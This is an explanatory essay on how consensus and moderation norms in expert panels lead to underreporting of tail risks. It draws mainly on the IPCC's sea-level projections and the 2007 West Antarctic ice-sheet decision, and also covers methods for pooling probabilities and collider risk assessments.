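# Institutional norms of balance and moderation and the underreporting of tail risks

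## What a tail risk is and what it means to underreport one

A tail risk is an unlikely outcome that would do very great harm, such as the failure of a whole banking system or the collapse of an ice sheet. Governments learn about tail risks largely from assessments, which are reports by appointed panels that judge the evidence for decision-makers. These panels value balance, restraint and agreement. Researchers in several fields suspect that these values lead panels to leave tail risks out, play them down or avoid putting a number on them. Others think that moderate reports are about right and that alarms are often false. The dispute began well before official panels took up artificial intelligence, and climate science has the longest record of it.

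Sea level rise is one example. *Summary for Policymakers* (Allan, Arias and colleagues, 2021) summarises a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. It projects a likely rise in global sea level of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 if emissions are very high. A planner who read only that sentence might reasonably build a sea wall for a little over a metre. The summary then adds that it cannot rule out a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100, or 5 metres by 2150, because the behaviour of ice sheets is so uncertain. A report that left out this warning would contain nothing false, but the planner would not know that the sea might rise by nearly twice the top of the likely range.

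### Central estimates, ranges and tails

Suppose a panel advises a coastal town on sea-level rise by 2100, and the town's engineers calculate the damage each level would cause.

| Rise by 2100 | Probability | Damage if it happens | Probability × damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 m | 15% | none | £0 |
| 0.5 to 1.0 m | 70% | £20 million | £14 million |
| 1.0 to 1.5 m | 14% | £100 million | £14 million |
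| Above 1.5 m | 1% | £10 billion | £100 million |

The first two columns together form a probability distribution, which lists every possible outcome and its chance, with the chances adding up to 100%. The central estimate is the value the panel treats as most likely or as the middle of its range, here about 0.75 metres. The bottom row is the upper tail.

The last column adds up to £128 million. This is the expected damage, the average across the possible outcomes weighted by their chances. The 1% outcome contributes £100 million of that, or 78%, while the outcome with a 70% chance contributes 11%. If the true chance of the worst outcome were 2% instead of 1%, the expected damage would rise to about £227 million, but the central estimate and the 0.5 to 1.0 metre range would stay the same. Exaggerating the chance distorts the sum just as badly. If the true chance were one in a thousand, the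 expected damage would be about £39 million, and a panel that reported 1% would have more than tripled it.

Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) write in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* that risk depends on both probability and consequence, and they encourage authors to quantify the tails where they can. Climate assessments may fall short of this advice in practice. The climate scientist Rowan Sutton argues in NCAS's *Why climate science needs to learn from risk assessment* that they often concentrate on how likely a future is and only later consider its impact, although unlikely, high-impact events carry the highest risks.

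In IPCC usage, "likely" means a probability of 66 to 100%, so the town's 0.5 to 1.0 metre range qualifies, but as much as a third of the probability can lie outside a likely range. *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023) examined five regional assessments that used the IPCC's 2013 sea-level numbers and had no IPCC author as a co-author. In four of the five, the likely range was treated as holding 90% of the probability, when the IPCC authors had meant about 66%. This reduced the stated chance of an outcome outside the range from about one in three to one in ten.

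Confidence is a separate scale, running from very low to very high, that describes how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. The guidance warns against reading it as a probability. The "low confidence" attached to the sentence about 2 metres means that the evidence is thin and disputed, and does not indicate how probable 2 metres is.

### Four ways to underreport a tail

A report underreports a tail risk when it presents the risk as smaller, vaguer or less prominent than the evidence or the authors' own beliefs warrant. People who accuse a report of this can mean at least four different things.

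A panel can set its central estimate too low. If the town's panel had centred its distribution on 0.55 metres when the evidence pointed to 0.75, the rest of the distribution, including the tail, would have shifted down too. Ordinary measurements expose an error in the central estimate fairly soon, but they reveal much less about the tail, because a panel can be right about the middle of a distribution and badly wrong about its end.

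A panel can also get the middle of a range right but report too narrow a range. Garner and Keller (2017), in *When tails wag the decision*, show how this can happen unintentionally. They took 43 estimates of climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide), each from a complex climate model. Each model is roughly its builders' best estimate of the system, so the 43 values show only how much best estimates differ, and they leave zero probability for anything above the highest one. Garner and Keller then ran these values, and 23 published probability distributions for the same quantity, through simple models of temperature and sea level. The 43 estimates gave a rise of 0.81 to 1.12 metres by 2100. The published distributions together ran from 0.13 to 1.25 metres, and the narrower range missed between 8.5% and 91.8% of their probability. Only a small part of what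 it missed lay in the upper tail, so the method mostly excluded lower rises. But engineers often design coastal defences to fail no more than once in several decades, or even once in thousands of years, so even a small probability in the upper tail can change the design.

Leaving a process out of the calculation also shortens a range. According to Kopp and colleagues, the first three IPCC reports, from 1990 to 2001, left rapid ice-sheet changes out of their sea-level tables. The reports did discuss the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet, but described it as unlikely within the century.

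A tail risk can also be underreported when a report's chapters describe it more fully than the summary, which is the part most officials read. A chapter of the 2007 IPCC report had a table with an illustrative figure for faster ice loss, up to 0.17 metres. The matching table in the summary omitted this figure and indicated only in a column heading that the range excluded such changes. The summary's text did warn that larger values were possible, but a reader who copied only the table would have left that warning out.

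Finally, authors can name a tail in words and give it no likelihood, as in the 2021 sentence about 2 metres. In a note to one of their figures, Allan and colleagues call the ice-sheet processes behind it "low-likelihood", and they draw a dashed curve for them outside the likely range, but they never say how low the likelihood is. Whether this counts as underreporting depends on what the authors could have known. When the IPCC declined in 2007 to give a likely range for sea level, some observers called the refusal courageous, but Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues write in *Climate change prediction* that a refusal to estimate might be "the ultimate version of under-prediction". The IPCC's guidance asks for numbers on the tails, yet it also tells authors that confidence should be high or very high before they assign a likelihood to an event. Evidence about catastrophes that have not happened is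 seldom that good, so authors who follow the guidance will often describe the risk only in words.

### Why panels value balance and moderation

The norm of moderation is the expectation that experts stay restrained and avoid dramatic conclusions. One respectable reason for it is credibility. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse's team that assessments follow a "crying wolf principle", under which people stop listening to experts who raise the alarm too often. Another is the need for agreement. Many authors have to accept an assessment's text, and sometimes government representatives have to approve it too. Dramatic sentences based on thin evidence are presumably the easiest to object to.

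Moderation also protects science from fads. Researchers put the burden of proof on whoever makes a new claim, and many demand 95% or even 99% confidence before accepting an effect as real. This guards well against false findings, but it also means that researchers miss some real effects. Brysse and colleagues think the habit is probably good for science overall but potentially harmful where delay has serious consequences. They suspect that it biases assessments towards less alarming predictions, a hypothesis they call "erring on the side of least drama".

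Working in a group adds another pressure to underreport tail risks. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, which makes their ranges too narrow. Combining several experts' probabilities into one figure, known as pooling, can further lower the probability given to extreme outcomes.

The norm of balance is the expectation that a report gives opposing views or outcomes even treatment. It works well when the evidence is roughly even but misleads when the evidence is lopsided. The standard example is newspaper coverage of global warming. In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) sampled 636 articles on the subject published between 1988 and 2002 in four leading American newspapers. Of the 340 that dealt with whether humans contribute to warming, 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that they do and the view that natural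 fluctuations explain all of it. Another 35% reported both views but stressed the human contribution, the approach closest to the scientific position at the time. Each reporter may have been fair to the people quoted, but readers got the false impression that scientists were evenly divided.

Inkstain's blog post *Boykoff Revisited* (2008) accepts that the newspapers had a false-balance problem but objects that the study confuses what the science shows with what governments should do about it. The objection seems fair, but it applies to a second measure in the study, on coverage of policy, and doesn't affect the 53% figure. The result is also old. McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021) repeated the exercise in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?*, using 17 newspapers in five countries for 2005 to 2019. Of 2,662 relevant articles, 90% represented the science accurately and only 150 were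 falsely balanced. They complain that other writers still cite the 2004 paper as evidence of a continuing problem.

In the newspapers, balance diluted a warning that most experts shared, but it can have the opposite effect on a tail risk. The alarming outcome is by definition improbable, so a panel that gave it half the space could easily make it look more likely than it is. Whether equal treatment overstates or understates a risk therefore depends on the evidence. Moderation is the more plausible cause of underreporting, since it pushes only toward understatement.

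### What would count as evidence

The most direct evidence of underreporting would be a gap between what authors believe and what they publish. Brysse's team collected some. Shanklin said in 2009 that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios "were actually worse than those in the report". Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who contributed to two IPCC assessments, said that each report had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities. These are two people's impressions, without figures. Written records would be much stronger evidence, and panels could get them by following the IPCC guidance that each author write down a personal estimate before the group discussion. If panels kept and published those notes, anyone could compare them with the final text.

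A documented omission is easier to check, because doing so doesn't require knowing what anyone was thinking or waiting to see what happens. For example, a 2009 review found that no IPCC projection had counted the gases that thawing permafrost would release. By one estimate, permafrost holds 1,672 gigatonnes of carbon, more than twice as much as the atmosphere. Those gases would add to the warming, so the omission biases the projections downward. The size of the bias is less clear, because only part of the carbon would escape in a century.

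Forecasts are calibrated if, over many of them, events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. If a panel gives a hundred separate events a 1% chance each, about one of them should occur. If five occur, the panel's estimates were probably too low. But panels rarely make a hundred comparable forecasts of catastrophe, and critics tend to judge them on a single one.

One case cannot settle whether an estimate was too low. Suppose one panel puts the yearly chance of some disaster at 1% and another puts it at 5%. The chance of ten years without a disaster is 90% if the first panel is right and 60% if the second is, so a decade without one is only weak evidence for the first panel. A disaster next year would be stronger evidence for the second, because it is five times as probable under that panel's estimate. But someone who had good reason to think the first panel ten times as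 likely to be right should still favour it afterwards, by two to one.

People rarely reason this way after the event. In February 1992 NASA scientists found very high levels of an ozone-destroying chemical over the Arctic and warned that a major ozone hole could open there that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, the clouds that drive ozone destruction did not form, and no hole appeared. A *Washington Times* editorial accused NASA of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman promised no further press release until the agency had "a complete story to tell". In the winter of 2010–11, after an unusually long cold spell, Arctic ozone fell to its lowest level on record. Neither outcome shows whether the 1992 warning was reasonable, because the scientists had said only that a hole could form, and whether it did depended on the weather.

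A probability of zero is the exception, because a single event can refute it. Anyone who treats a range like that of the 43 climate models as the whole distribution has in effect assigned zero probability to everything outside it, so one result outside the range would show the mistake.

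## How combining expert judgements shrinks the reported tail

Suppose a government asks a panel of ten experts for the chance that some catastrophe will kill a million people in the next decade. Eight put it at 0.1% and two put it at 10%. To report a single figure, the panel has to pool these answers, and the result depends heavily on the rule it picks.

| Rule | Pooled probability | Expected deaths | Pooled probability if the two outliers had answered 50% |
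|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 2.08% | 20,800 | 10.08% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.26% | about 2,600 | 0.40% |
| Median | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Minimum that all ten accept | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.1% |

The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average, and the median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted. For the geometric mean of odds, the panel converts each probability to odds (0.1% is 1 to 999, and 10% is 1 to 9), multiplies the ten odds together, takes the tenth root and converts the result back to a probability. The last row shows what a consensus rule would produce, such as the one the United Nations scientific panel on AI uses. All ten experts can agree that the chance is at least 0.1%, including the two who think it is 10%.

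The expected deaths differ by a factor of 20 although the experts' answers are the same. Under the median or the agreed minimum, the two outliers could have given any higher figure without affecting the result. The arithmetic mean has the opposite weakness, since it barely responds to changes in the low answers. If the other eight had answered 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the mean would have fallen only from 2.08% to 2.00%, while the geometric mean of odds would have dropped to 0.006%.

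### What each rule assumes

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out when each common rule gives the right answer. Averaging is correct when one of the sources is right and nobody can tell which. A minister who thinks one of the ten experts is right, but has no idea which, should therefore use the average, 2.08%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* starts from the same situation, in which one expert says 1%, another says 10% and the reader doesn't know which to trust.

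The geometric mean of odds makes more sense when every expert knows something useful. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) interprets it as an average of the experts' evidence. A very low estimate then pulls the result down as strongly as a high one pulls it up, which seems right if the low estimate is well grounded.

Both rules can give the wrong answer when experts hold separate pieces of evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with a coin whose chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 100%. Two experts forecast tomorrow's toss. If both saw the same practice toss land heads, each should put the chance of heads at two-thirds, and so should the panel. If each saw a different toss land heads, each should still say two-thirds, but the panel knows of two heads and should say three-quarters.

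Forecasters often correct for this by moving the pooled figure further from 50%, which they call extremizing. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) cites earlier work showing that a plain average is generally not extreme enough. But extremizing a 2% estimate for a catastrophe moves it towards zero, which can be badly wrong. Suppose two experts start from a base rate of 0.1%, and each finds an independent warning sign that raises their estimate to 1%. Tammet and colleagues' formula for this case multiplies the experts' odds and divides by the odds they started from, which gives about 9%. Multiplying the odds as if both experts had started from 50% would give 0.01%.

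A panel that favours the lower figures in the table because the two outliers may be wrong has to decide how much to discount them. They may have made a mistake, or the government may have invited them because they hold alarming views. If *w* is the chance that the outliers are right and the majority wrong, the pooled probability is 10% × *w* + 0.1% × (1 − *w*). The plain average sets *w* at 20%. Cutting it to one in eleven still leaves a 1% chance of catastrophe. To get down to 0.26%, the panel would have to give the outliers only a 1.6% chance of being right.

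Discounting a minority of experts might be fair if someone had found an error in their reasoning. The fact that they are outnumbered is a weaker reason, because eight experts who rely on the same model don't supply eight independent pieces of evidence. Some structured elicitations weight experts by how well they answer test questions instead of giving every expert equal weight.

### Which rule forecasts best

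Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, tested pooling on 70 AI forecasters that had answered questions about real events. They sorted the forecasters into 16 groups and tested whether two weaker members of a group could together match the strongest. They combined each pair's probabilities using weights learned from separate forecasts. In 11 groups, a pair matched or beat the strongest forecaster, and in all 16, a pair came within 5% of its error score. Adding more forecasters did not consistently help.

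The evidence for the geometric mean of odds is mixed. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), it did not consistently beat the arithmetic mean at combining repeated AI forecasts of the same question, but Tammet and colleagues cite two 2014 studies in which an extremized version improved scores in forecasting tournaments. Learned weights look promising, but a panel can learn them only from its members' records on comparable forecasts, which rarely exist for catastrophes.

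The usual scoring method is also a poor guide to tails. Peng's team used the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). If the true chance is 2.08% and a panel says 0.1%, its error adds only 0.0004 to its average penalty. If the true chance is 50% and a panel says 40%, its error adds 0.01, or 25 times as much. Reliably exposing the first panel's mistake would take many hundreds of questions about comparably rare events.

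### When a panel should warn

A panel may also have to decide whether to sound an alarm. Let *p* be the probability of the catastrophe, *C* the cost of a false alarm and *L* the cost of a miss. If the panel warns, it has raised a false alarm with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*. If it stays silent, the expected cost is *p* × *L*. Warning is the cheaper choice when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which rearranges to *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

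If a miss is 99 times as harmful to society as a false alarm, then *C* = 1, *L* = 99 and the threshold is 1%. Of the four figures, only the arithmetic mean of the ten experts' answers is above the threshold, so whether the public gets a warning depends on the pooling rule.

The people writing the report may face different consequences. Suppose critics would blame them four times as much for a false alarm as for a miss. Then *C* = 4, *L* = 1 and their threshold is 80%. At any probability between 1% and 80%, society would want a warning but the assessors would be better off keeping quiet. This ratio is invented, but there is some evidence that the blame is lopsided. After describing the attacks on NASA over its 1992 ozone warning, Brysse and colleagues write that they know of no comparable case in which environmentalists or the political left criticised scientists for too little drama.

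Statisticians call a false alarm a Type 1 error and a miss a Type 2 error, and Brysse's team note that some of them regard a miss as only a missed opportunity. The 95% confidence that many researchers demand limits how often they announce an effect when none exists. It doesn't tell them how probable the effect is, so it differs from a rule to warn only when the effect is 95% probable. But researchers who demand it whatever the stakes are treating the relative harm of the two errors as fixed, when missing a catastrophe may do far more harm than missing a effect that is merely curious.

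There is a good argument for a threshold above 1%. If a panel warned whenever the probability was just above 1%, about 99 in 100 of its warnings would be false alarms, and people would soon stop listening. If this made each false alarm ten times as harmful, the threshold would rise to about 9%, and even the arithmetic mean would fall below it. A panel can avoid much of this problem by reporting the 2% and letting officials decide how to respond.

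### Why consensus panels leave extremes out

Some panels leave tail risks out of their reports entirely. Patt's working paper *Assessing Extreme Outcomes* (1997), which preceded his article *Extreme outcomes* (1999), suggests that they do so strategically. He argues that readers tend to either dismiss very small probabilities or inflate them, so members of a consensus panel will disagree about how to present such a risk. Some will want to call it a major threat, and others will object that even mentioning it gives the idea a legitimacy it doesn't deserve, so the easiest compromise is to leave it out.

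Patt checked 38 climate assessments from 1981 to 1997 for discussion of a rapid collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet, which could raise sea level by about five metres. Of the 14 that sought agreement among a broad panel, nine never mentioned it and two discussed it in detail. Of the 17 written by paid advisers for a particular organisation, five never mentioned it and nine discussed it in detail. Five of the seven advocacy reports mentioned it briefly.

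Timing explains part of the difference. Most of the detailed discussions date from 1981 to 1985, before research began to make a sudden collapse look less likely, and most of the consensus reports came later. But Patt still found advisers more likely to mention the collapse after he controlled for the year and length of each report. Even among reports from 1987 onwards, nine of the eleven consensus reports omitted the collapse, compared with four of the nine advisory ones.

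The sample is small, Patt classified the reports himself, and several of the advisory ones were about sea level, so their authors could hardly avoid the subject. His figures also aren't evidence of anyone's motives. Still, panels could have reported a collapse they considered unlikely. In 1997 the glaciologist Charles Bentley put the chance of a rapid collapse in the next century or two at roughly 0.1%, and a panel that agreed with him could have printed that figure next to the five metres.

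### When the calculation itself may be wrong

In the warning formula, the threshold falls towards zero as the harm *L* grows, so anyone could demand action by describing a sufficiently terrible outcome. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that it is not relevant to AI, where the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. When a report does give a tiny probability, readers need to know how far they can trust that figure.

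Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Write *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for a sound argument, and read P(*X* | *A*) as the probability of *X* given *A*. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

Suppose a report calculates the risk of a catastrophe as one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The possibility of a flawed argument then adds one in a million to the risk, so the total is about a thousand times the report's figure. If the report had calculated a risk of 10%, the same doubts would make almost no difference.

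One in a thousand is not an especially pessimistic estimate of the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many serious errors never lead to a retraction. Mistakes also happen when the stakes are high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

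A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than the report's figure, but a risk of one in a billion can't fall by much. A bigger weakness is that the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails is usually a guess, and a mistake in a safety proof doesn't make the activity dangerous. Applied carelessly, the reasoning would rule out dropping a pencil. Ord's team answer that when nobody can think of how dropping it could cause a catastrophe, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to end the world.

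The formula also applies to the ten experts. Suppose the eight in the majority all rely on one model, which has a 5% chance of being wrong, and that if the model is wrong, the outliers' estimate of 10% is correct. The eight should then raise their own estimate from 0.1% to about 0.6%.

Particle colliders are the best-known example. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven in the United States, some people feared that it might create "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter that could convert the Earth into the same kind of matter. Two groups of physicists set upper limits on this risk. They reasoned that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years, and the Moon and stars still exist. One group's main limit was 2 in 100 million over ten years, which they called "safe and stringent".

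Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied that limit by the world's six billion people and found that it allowed for 120 expected deaths. The other group's weakest limit, one in 100,000, allowed for 60,000. In an earlier draft, that group had said a limit of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". They removed the phrase after Kent objected. As he understood it, the American government had already authorised the experiments, partly on the basis of the original draft.

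These were upper limits, and Kent accepts that the true risk is zero if current physics is right. He objects that the physicists called the limits reassuring without comparing them with any safety standard. British rules on nuclear waste allowed at most a one-in-a-million yearly risk of killing about five people. Kent calculated that the same standard, applied to everyone on Earth, would require a yearly risk well below one in a million billion. The leader of CERN's panel called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. It is hard to see why, since a risk to everyone is surely worse than the same risk to one person.

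Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the safety argument after the collider had been running for five years. Nobody would be around to observe a destroyed Earth, so our survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Their corrected limit on the risk was less than one in a trillion per year, which was more reassuring than the old limit, so the conclusion that the collider was safe held despite the flaw.

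Ord and colleagues recommend using several independent arguments, so that one can hold if another fails. They praise a 2008 study of black holes at CERN's Large Hadron Collider for doing this, but wanted more work on the chance of error. A single very small number is much less convincing. Nobody can be sure enough of not having made a mistake to justify a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, which a physicist named Mangano spoke of at an Oxford conference, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017).

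### Tails beyond the models

Panels that rely on computer models can leave out the tail in a similar way, as happened with the 43 best estimates of climate sensitivity that Garner and Keller examined. If a panel asked the ten experts only what they expected to happen, all ten would answer "no catastrophe". A reader who mistook the spread of those answers for the full range of possibilities would conclude that the risk was zero.

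Modellers have a practical excuse, since they lack the computing power to run more than a limited number of complex models. Garner and Keller used simpler models, so they could draw 50,000 values from each published distribution. By 2030, well within the lifetime of a sea wall, the extremes of their sea-level projections differed from those of the 43-model set.

How much a missing tail matters depends on how quickly probabilities shrink as outcomes get worse. Legal Planet's *Extreme Events* (2010) gives the example of human height. If the tallest man is about eight feet tall, the next record-holder might be 8'2", but nobody expects him to be sixteen feet. A fat-tailed distribution does produce such leaps. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that uncertainty about climate change has a fat tail, and that a small chance of extreme warming could therefore dominate the economic calculation.

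Suppose a loss of £1 billion has a probability of one half, £2 billion a quarter, £4 billion an eighth, and so on. Each possible loss adds £0.5 billion to the expected loss. Ten of them make £5 billion, twenty make £10 billion, and an endless list makes the expected loss infinite.

The main objection is that the infinity comes from the assumptions. People cannot lose more than everything they have, so the list must stop somewhere, and the total depends on where the analyst stops it. The climate scientist Judith Curry (2014) makes a related point about climate sensitivity. She argues that its upper bound is not well defined, but that this is no reason to model it as the endless fat tail of a "mythical probability distribution". This is a fair criticism of an infinite answer, but it doesn't justify stopping at the top of the likely range.

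## The 2007 IPCC report and the West Antarctic ice sheet

In 2007 the IPCC published a range for future sea-level rise that did not allow for ice sheets flowing into the sea at an increasing rate. Critics argued that the panel had played down a catastrophic risk, and the panel's scientists replied that they knew too little to quantify it. The decision is unusually well documented because researchers later interviewed scientists who had worked on the problem and compared successive reports.

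The IPCC reviews published research and does none of its own. Governments nominate scientists, who write chapters in three working groups covering the physical science, the impacts of climate change and ways to limit it. Outside experts and governments comment on the drafts. Each working group condenses its findings into a Summary for Policymakers, which government delegates approve line by line. The 2007 report, the panel's fourth, took six years and had more than 450 lead authors. They relied mainly on peer-reviewed work that met a fixed deadline, which greatly affected how the report treated the ice sheets.

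### What the authors knew about the ice

The West Antarctic ice sheet rests on rock far below sea level. Ice flows from the interior to the coast, where it breaks off as icebergs or feeds floating ice shelves. The shelves hold back the glaciers behind them, so if a shelf breaks up, the glaciers can flow faster and carry more ice into the sea.

Until the early 2000s most researchers assumed that the flow of ice would not change quickly. On that assumption, Antarctica's effect on sea level this century would depend mainly on snowfall. Warmer air carries more moisture, so the models projected that the continent would gain ice and slightly lower the sea. Oppenheimer, Oreskes and colleagues (2019), in *Discerning Experts*, a book about how scientists assess environmental threats, show that the IPCC went from calling a collapse within the century "unlikely" in 1990 to calling it "very unlikely"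 in 2001. The 2001 report also gave a figure of up to three metres of sea-level rise over the next thousand years.

Then the ice began to change in ways the models could not reproduce. Between 31 January and 5 March 2002, a large section of the Larsen B ice shelf on the Antarctic Peninsula disintegrated, and the glaciers behind it sped up. Satellite measurements showed that Antarctica as a whole was losing ice. Some experts thought this was a temporary fluctuation and a poor guide to the coming centuries, but many West Antarctic specialists reconsidered their views because of these observations.

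### Four ways to print an unknown

According to Brysse and colleagues, the IPCC had at least four options for the 2007 report. One was to use the existing ice-sheet models and warn readers about their flaws. The IPCC decided against this because the models were unreliable on exactly the process in question.

Another option was to make several rough estimates by simpler methods and print them all, with a discussion of how far to trust each one. The writing team considered this, but research of this kind was only beginning to appear and had not yet passed peer review. Two studies with such estimates missed the deadline, although the team had seen some of the methods and findings.

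The third option they considered was to describe their figures as a probable lower bound. Readers would then have known that the sea would probably rise further than the figures indicated.

The 2007 report's sea-level projections added up the contributions that scientists could calculate reasonably well, which were the expansion of sea water as it warms, the melting of mountain glaciers and surface melting of the ice sheets. The projections also included a small allowance for ice flow, which assumed that Greenland and Antarctica would keep discharging ice at the rates observed between 1993 and 2003.

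The IPCC's summary gave six ranges for sea-level rise, one for each scenario of future emissions, which together run from 0.18 to 0.59 metres by the 2090s. In the text, the IPCC added that the upper ends would be 0.1 to 0.2 metres higher if ice flow increased in proportion to temperature, raising the top of the range to between 0.7 and 0.8 metres. It could not exclude larger values, but wrote that it understood too little "to assess their likelihood or provide a best estimate or an upper bound".

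The 2007 report was in one respect more worrying than the 2001 report, because it no longer called a large loss of ice this century very unlikely. But the top of its printed range for sea-level rise was lower. Anyone who compared only the numbers would have concluded that the danger had receded, whereas scientists had become less sure how large it was. A footnote partly explained the difference by noting that the ranges would have been similar if the two reports had treated uncertainty in the same way. Both ranges left out faster ice flow, but by 2007 satellites had observed it.

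### The dispute over the decision

Michael Oppenheimer, a Princeton climate scientist who had worked on the 2007 report, soon criticised it in public. In *The Limits of Consensus*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argued that the IPCC's emphasis on agreement drew attention to expected outcomes, and that the numbers for these then stuck in policymakers' minds. They added that governments already accepted the basic science, so they now needed to hear about the extreme possibilities that a consensus might leave out.

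Their argument on sea level, which Grist reprinted at length, was that models without rapid ice processes could not fully explain the rise that had already happened, so projections from those models might seriously understate future rise. The 2007 physical-science summary did not mention the West Antarctic ice sheet, although the 2001 summary had given a figure for it. As alternatives to the models, the IPCC could have extrapolated from observations or asked experts for their estimates in a structured way.

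The critics also pointed to an earlier failure to project the thinning of the ozone layer accurately. From 1974 onwards, nearly all the chemical models used for these projections left out reactions on the surfaces of particles, which most researchers had discounted. In 1985 scientists reported a huge seasonal hole over Antarctica, and the missing reactions turned out to be the cause. The ozone case is a stronger example than the ice sheet because its outcome is known.

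Solomon, Alley and three other IPCC authors replied in *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008). They called it misleading to suggest that a premature drive for consensus had led them to understate the risk, and they pointed to the warnings in the summary's text. The critics answered that readers notice the numbers in a prominent table but often ignore the qualifications around them. The regional planning reports that mistook a 66% range for a 90% one lend some support to the critics' argument.

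In later interviews, several IPCC authors, including Susan Solomon, Richard Alley and Jonathan Gregory, said they had made the best judgement possible with the information they had. Brysse's team accept that this may be true, but find it equally plausible, in hindsight, that the authors were too cautious.

The defence is convincing about the missing estimate but weaker about the presentation, since the authors could have called the range a probable lower bound without new research. That label would still have been a judgement, because they thought that ice flow could slow down as well as speed up.

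### What happened inside the writing teams

O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, used interviews and IPCC documents to work out why the 2001 agreement had broken down. The scientists they interviewed agreed that new data were the main cause. But the organisation of the report made the disagreement worse, because the writing teams were new, the IPCC was more prominent than before, and sea level no longer had its own chapter. The leaders of the physical-science group had divided the topic among four chapters, on snow and ice, the oceans, past climates and future projections.

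The 2007 IPCC report had no single chapter on sea level, which made it hard to tell a coherent story. The snow and ice chapter reported that Antarctica was losing ice. The summary said models projected that it would gain ice, unless faster ice flow outweighed the extra snowfall. A single chapter would have required one team to reconcile the two statements.

The IPCC's rules did not require the report to omit the number. Members of the report's climate sensitivity team also disagreed among themselves, but they published the full spread of plausible values with their probabilities. The working group on impacts gave a range for the long-term loss of ice from Greenland and Antarctica and said how confident it was.

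The people whom O'Reilly and her colleagues interviewed about the decision never mentioned any pressure to reach a consensus, which is awkward for the critics. The interviewees may have taken such pressure for granted and not noticed it, but that is speculation. O'Reilly and her colleagues concede that the IPCC authors may have been right not to force an agreement, although they could have published the competing numbers and said openly that they disagreed.

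In *On the rapid disintegration of projections*, a blog post about the study, Curry (2012) found no "shenanigans" by the scientists. She blamed overconfidence in 2001 and a failure in 2007 to explain what had changed. Curry is a critic of the IPCC consensus who usually worries more about overstated certainty than understated danger, but she also wanted the full range of plausible scenarios, including back-of-the-envelope ones.

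*Discerning Experts* explains more generally how agreement can weaken a warning. Scientists on a panel often feel they must present a united view to send policymakers a clear message, so they look for the minimum that everyone accepts. Nearly all the experts agreed that West Antarctica would lose most of its ice in the very long run if the world warmed enough, but they disagreed about whether this could begin soon. The statement they could all accept was therefore the reassuring one, much as the ten experts in the earlier example could all accept a 0.1% chance of catastrophe.

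The book acknowledges that a consensus could also fall on the more worried side if that was where the experts' views overlapped. Its account fits the series of assessments since the 1980s fairly well but, given what the interviewees said, fits the 2007 decision less well.

### Did the caution turn out to be a mistake?

Several scientists published higher estimates of sea-level rise soon after the 2007 report, some as high as two metres. Brysse and colleagues suggest that scientists' aversion to drama may therefore be stronger in groups than in individuals. This comparison alone doesn't show that, because the individuals had newer evidence and the highest of many separate estimates will nearly always exceed a group's joint figure.

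The IPCC's next report, in 2014, is better evidence on whether the 2007 range was too low. It included a projection of Antarctic ice flow for the first time, which, together with other adjustments, raised the estimate of sea level rise by 2100 by about 60%. The 2007 range was therefore too low by the panel's later standards, but it is still unknown whether sea level in the 2090s will exceed it.

A later episode shows why a panel might hesitate to publish a frightening new estimate. In 2016 Robert DeConto and David Pollard published a model in which tall ice cliffs collapse once the ice shelves in front of them are gone. It projected that Antarctica alone could add a metre to sea level by 2100 if emissions stayed high. In Anthropology News, Jessica O'Reilly, an anthropologist who studies Antarctic scientists, describes how researchers argued over whether the result was alarmist or simply alarming.

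In December 2019 O'Reilly heard DeConto tell an audience that the warming in the model had gone "too warm, too fast". He and Pollard had not corrected the model in time for the IPCC's special report on the oceans and ice that year, so the report omitted their study. If the uncorrected one-metre projection had appeared in a headline table, the IPCC would have had to withdraw it. Even without the study, the top of the report's likely range for total sea-level rise exceeded one metre, for the first time in the IPCC's history.

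Quanta Magazine's *How Soon Will the Seas Rise?* (2025) describes the timing and speed of West Antarctica's decline as far from settled. The IPCC was right in 2007 that it could not calculate this decline, but it could have shown more prominently how much its sea-level range left out.

### The least-drama hypothesis

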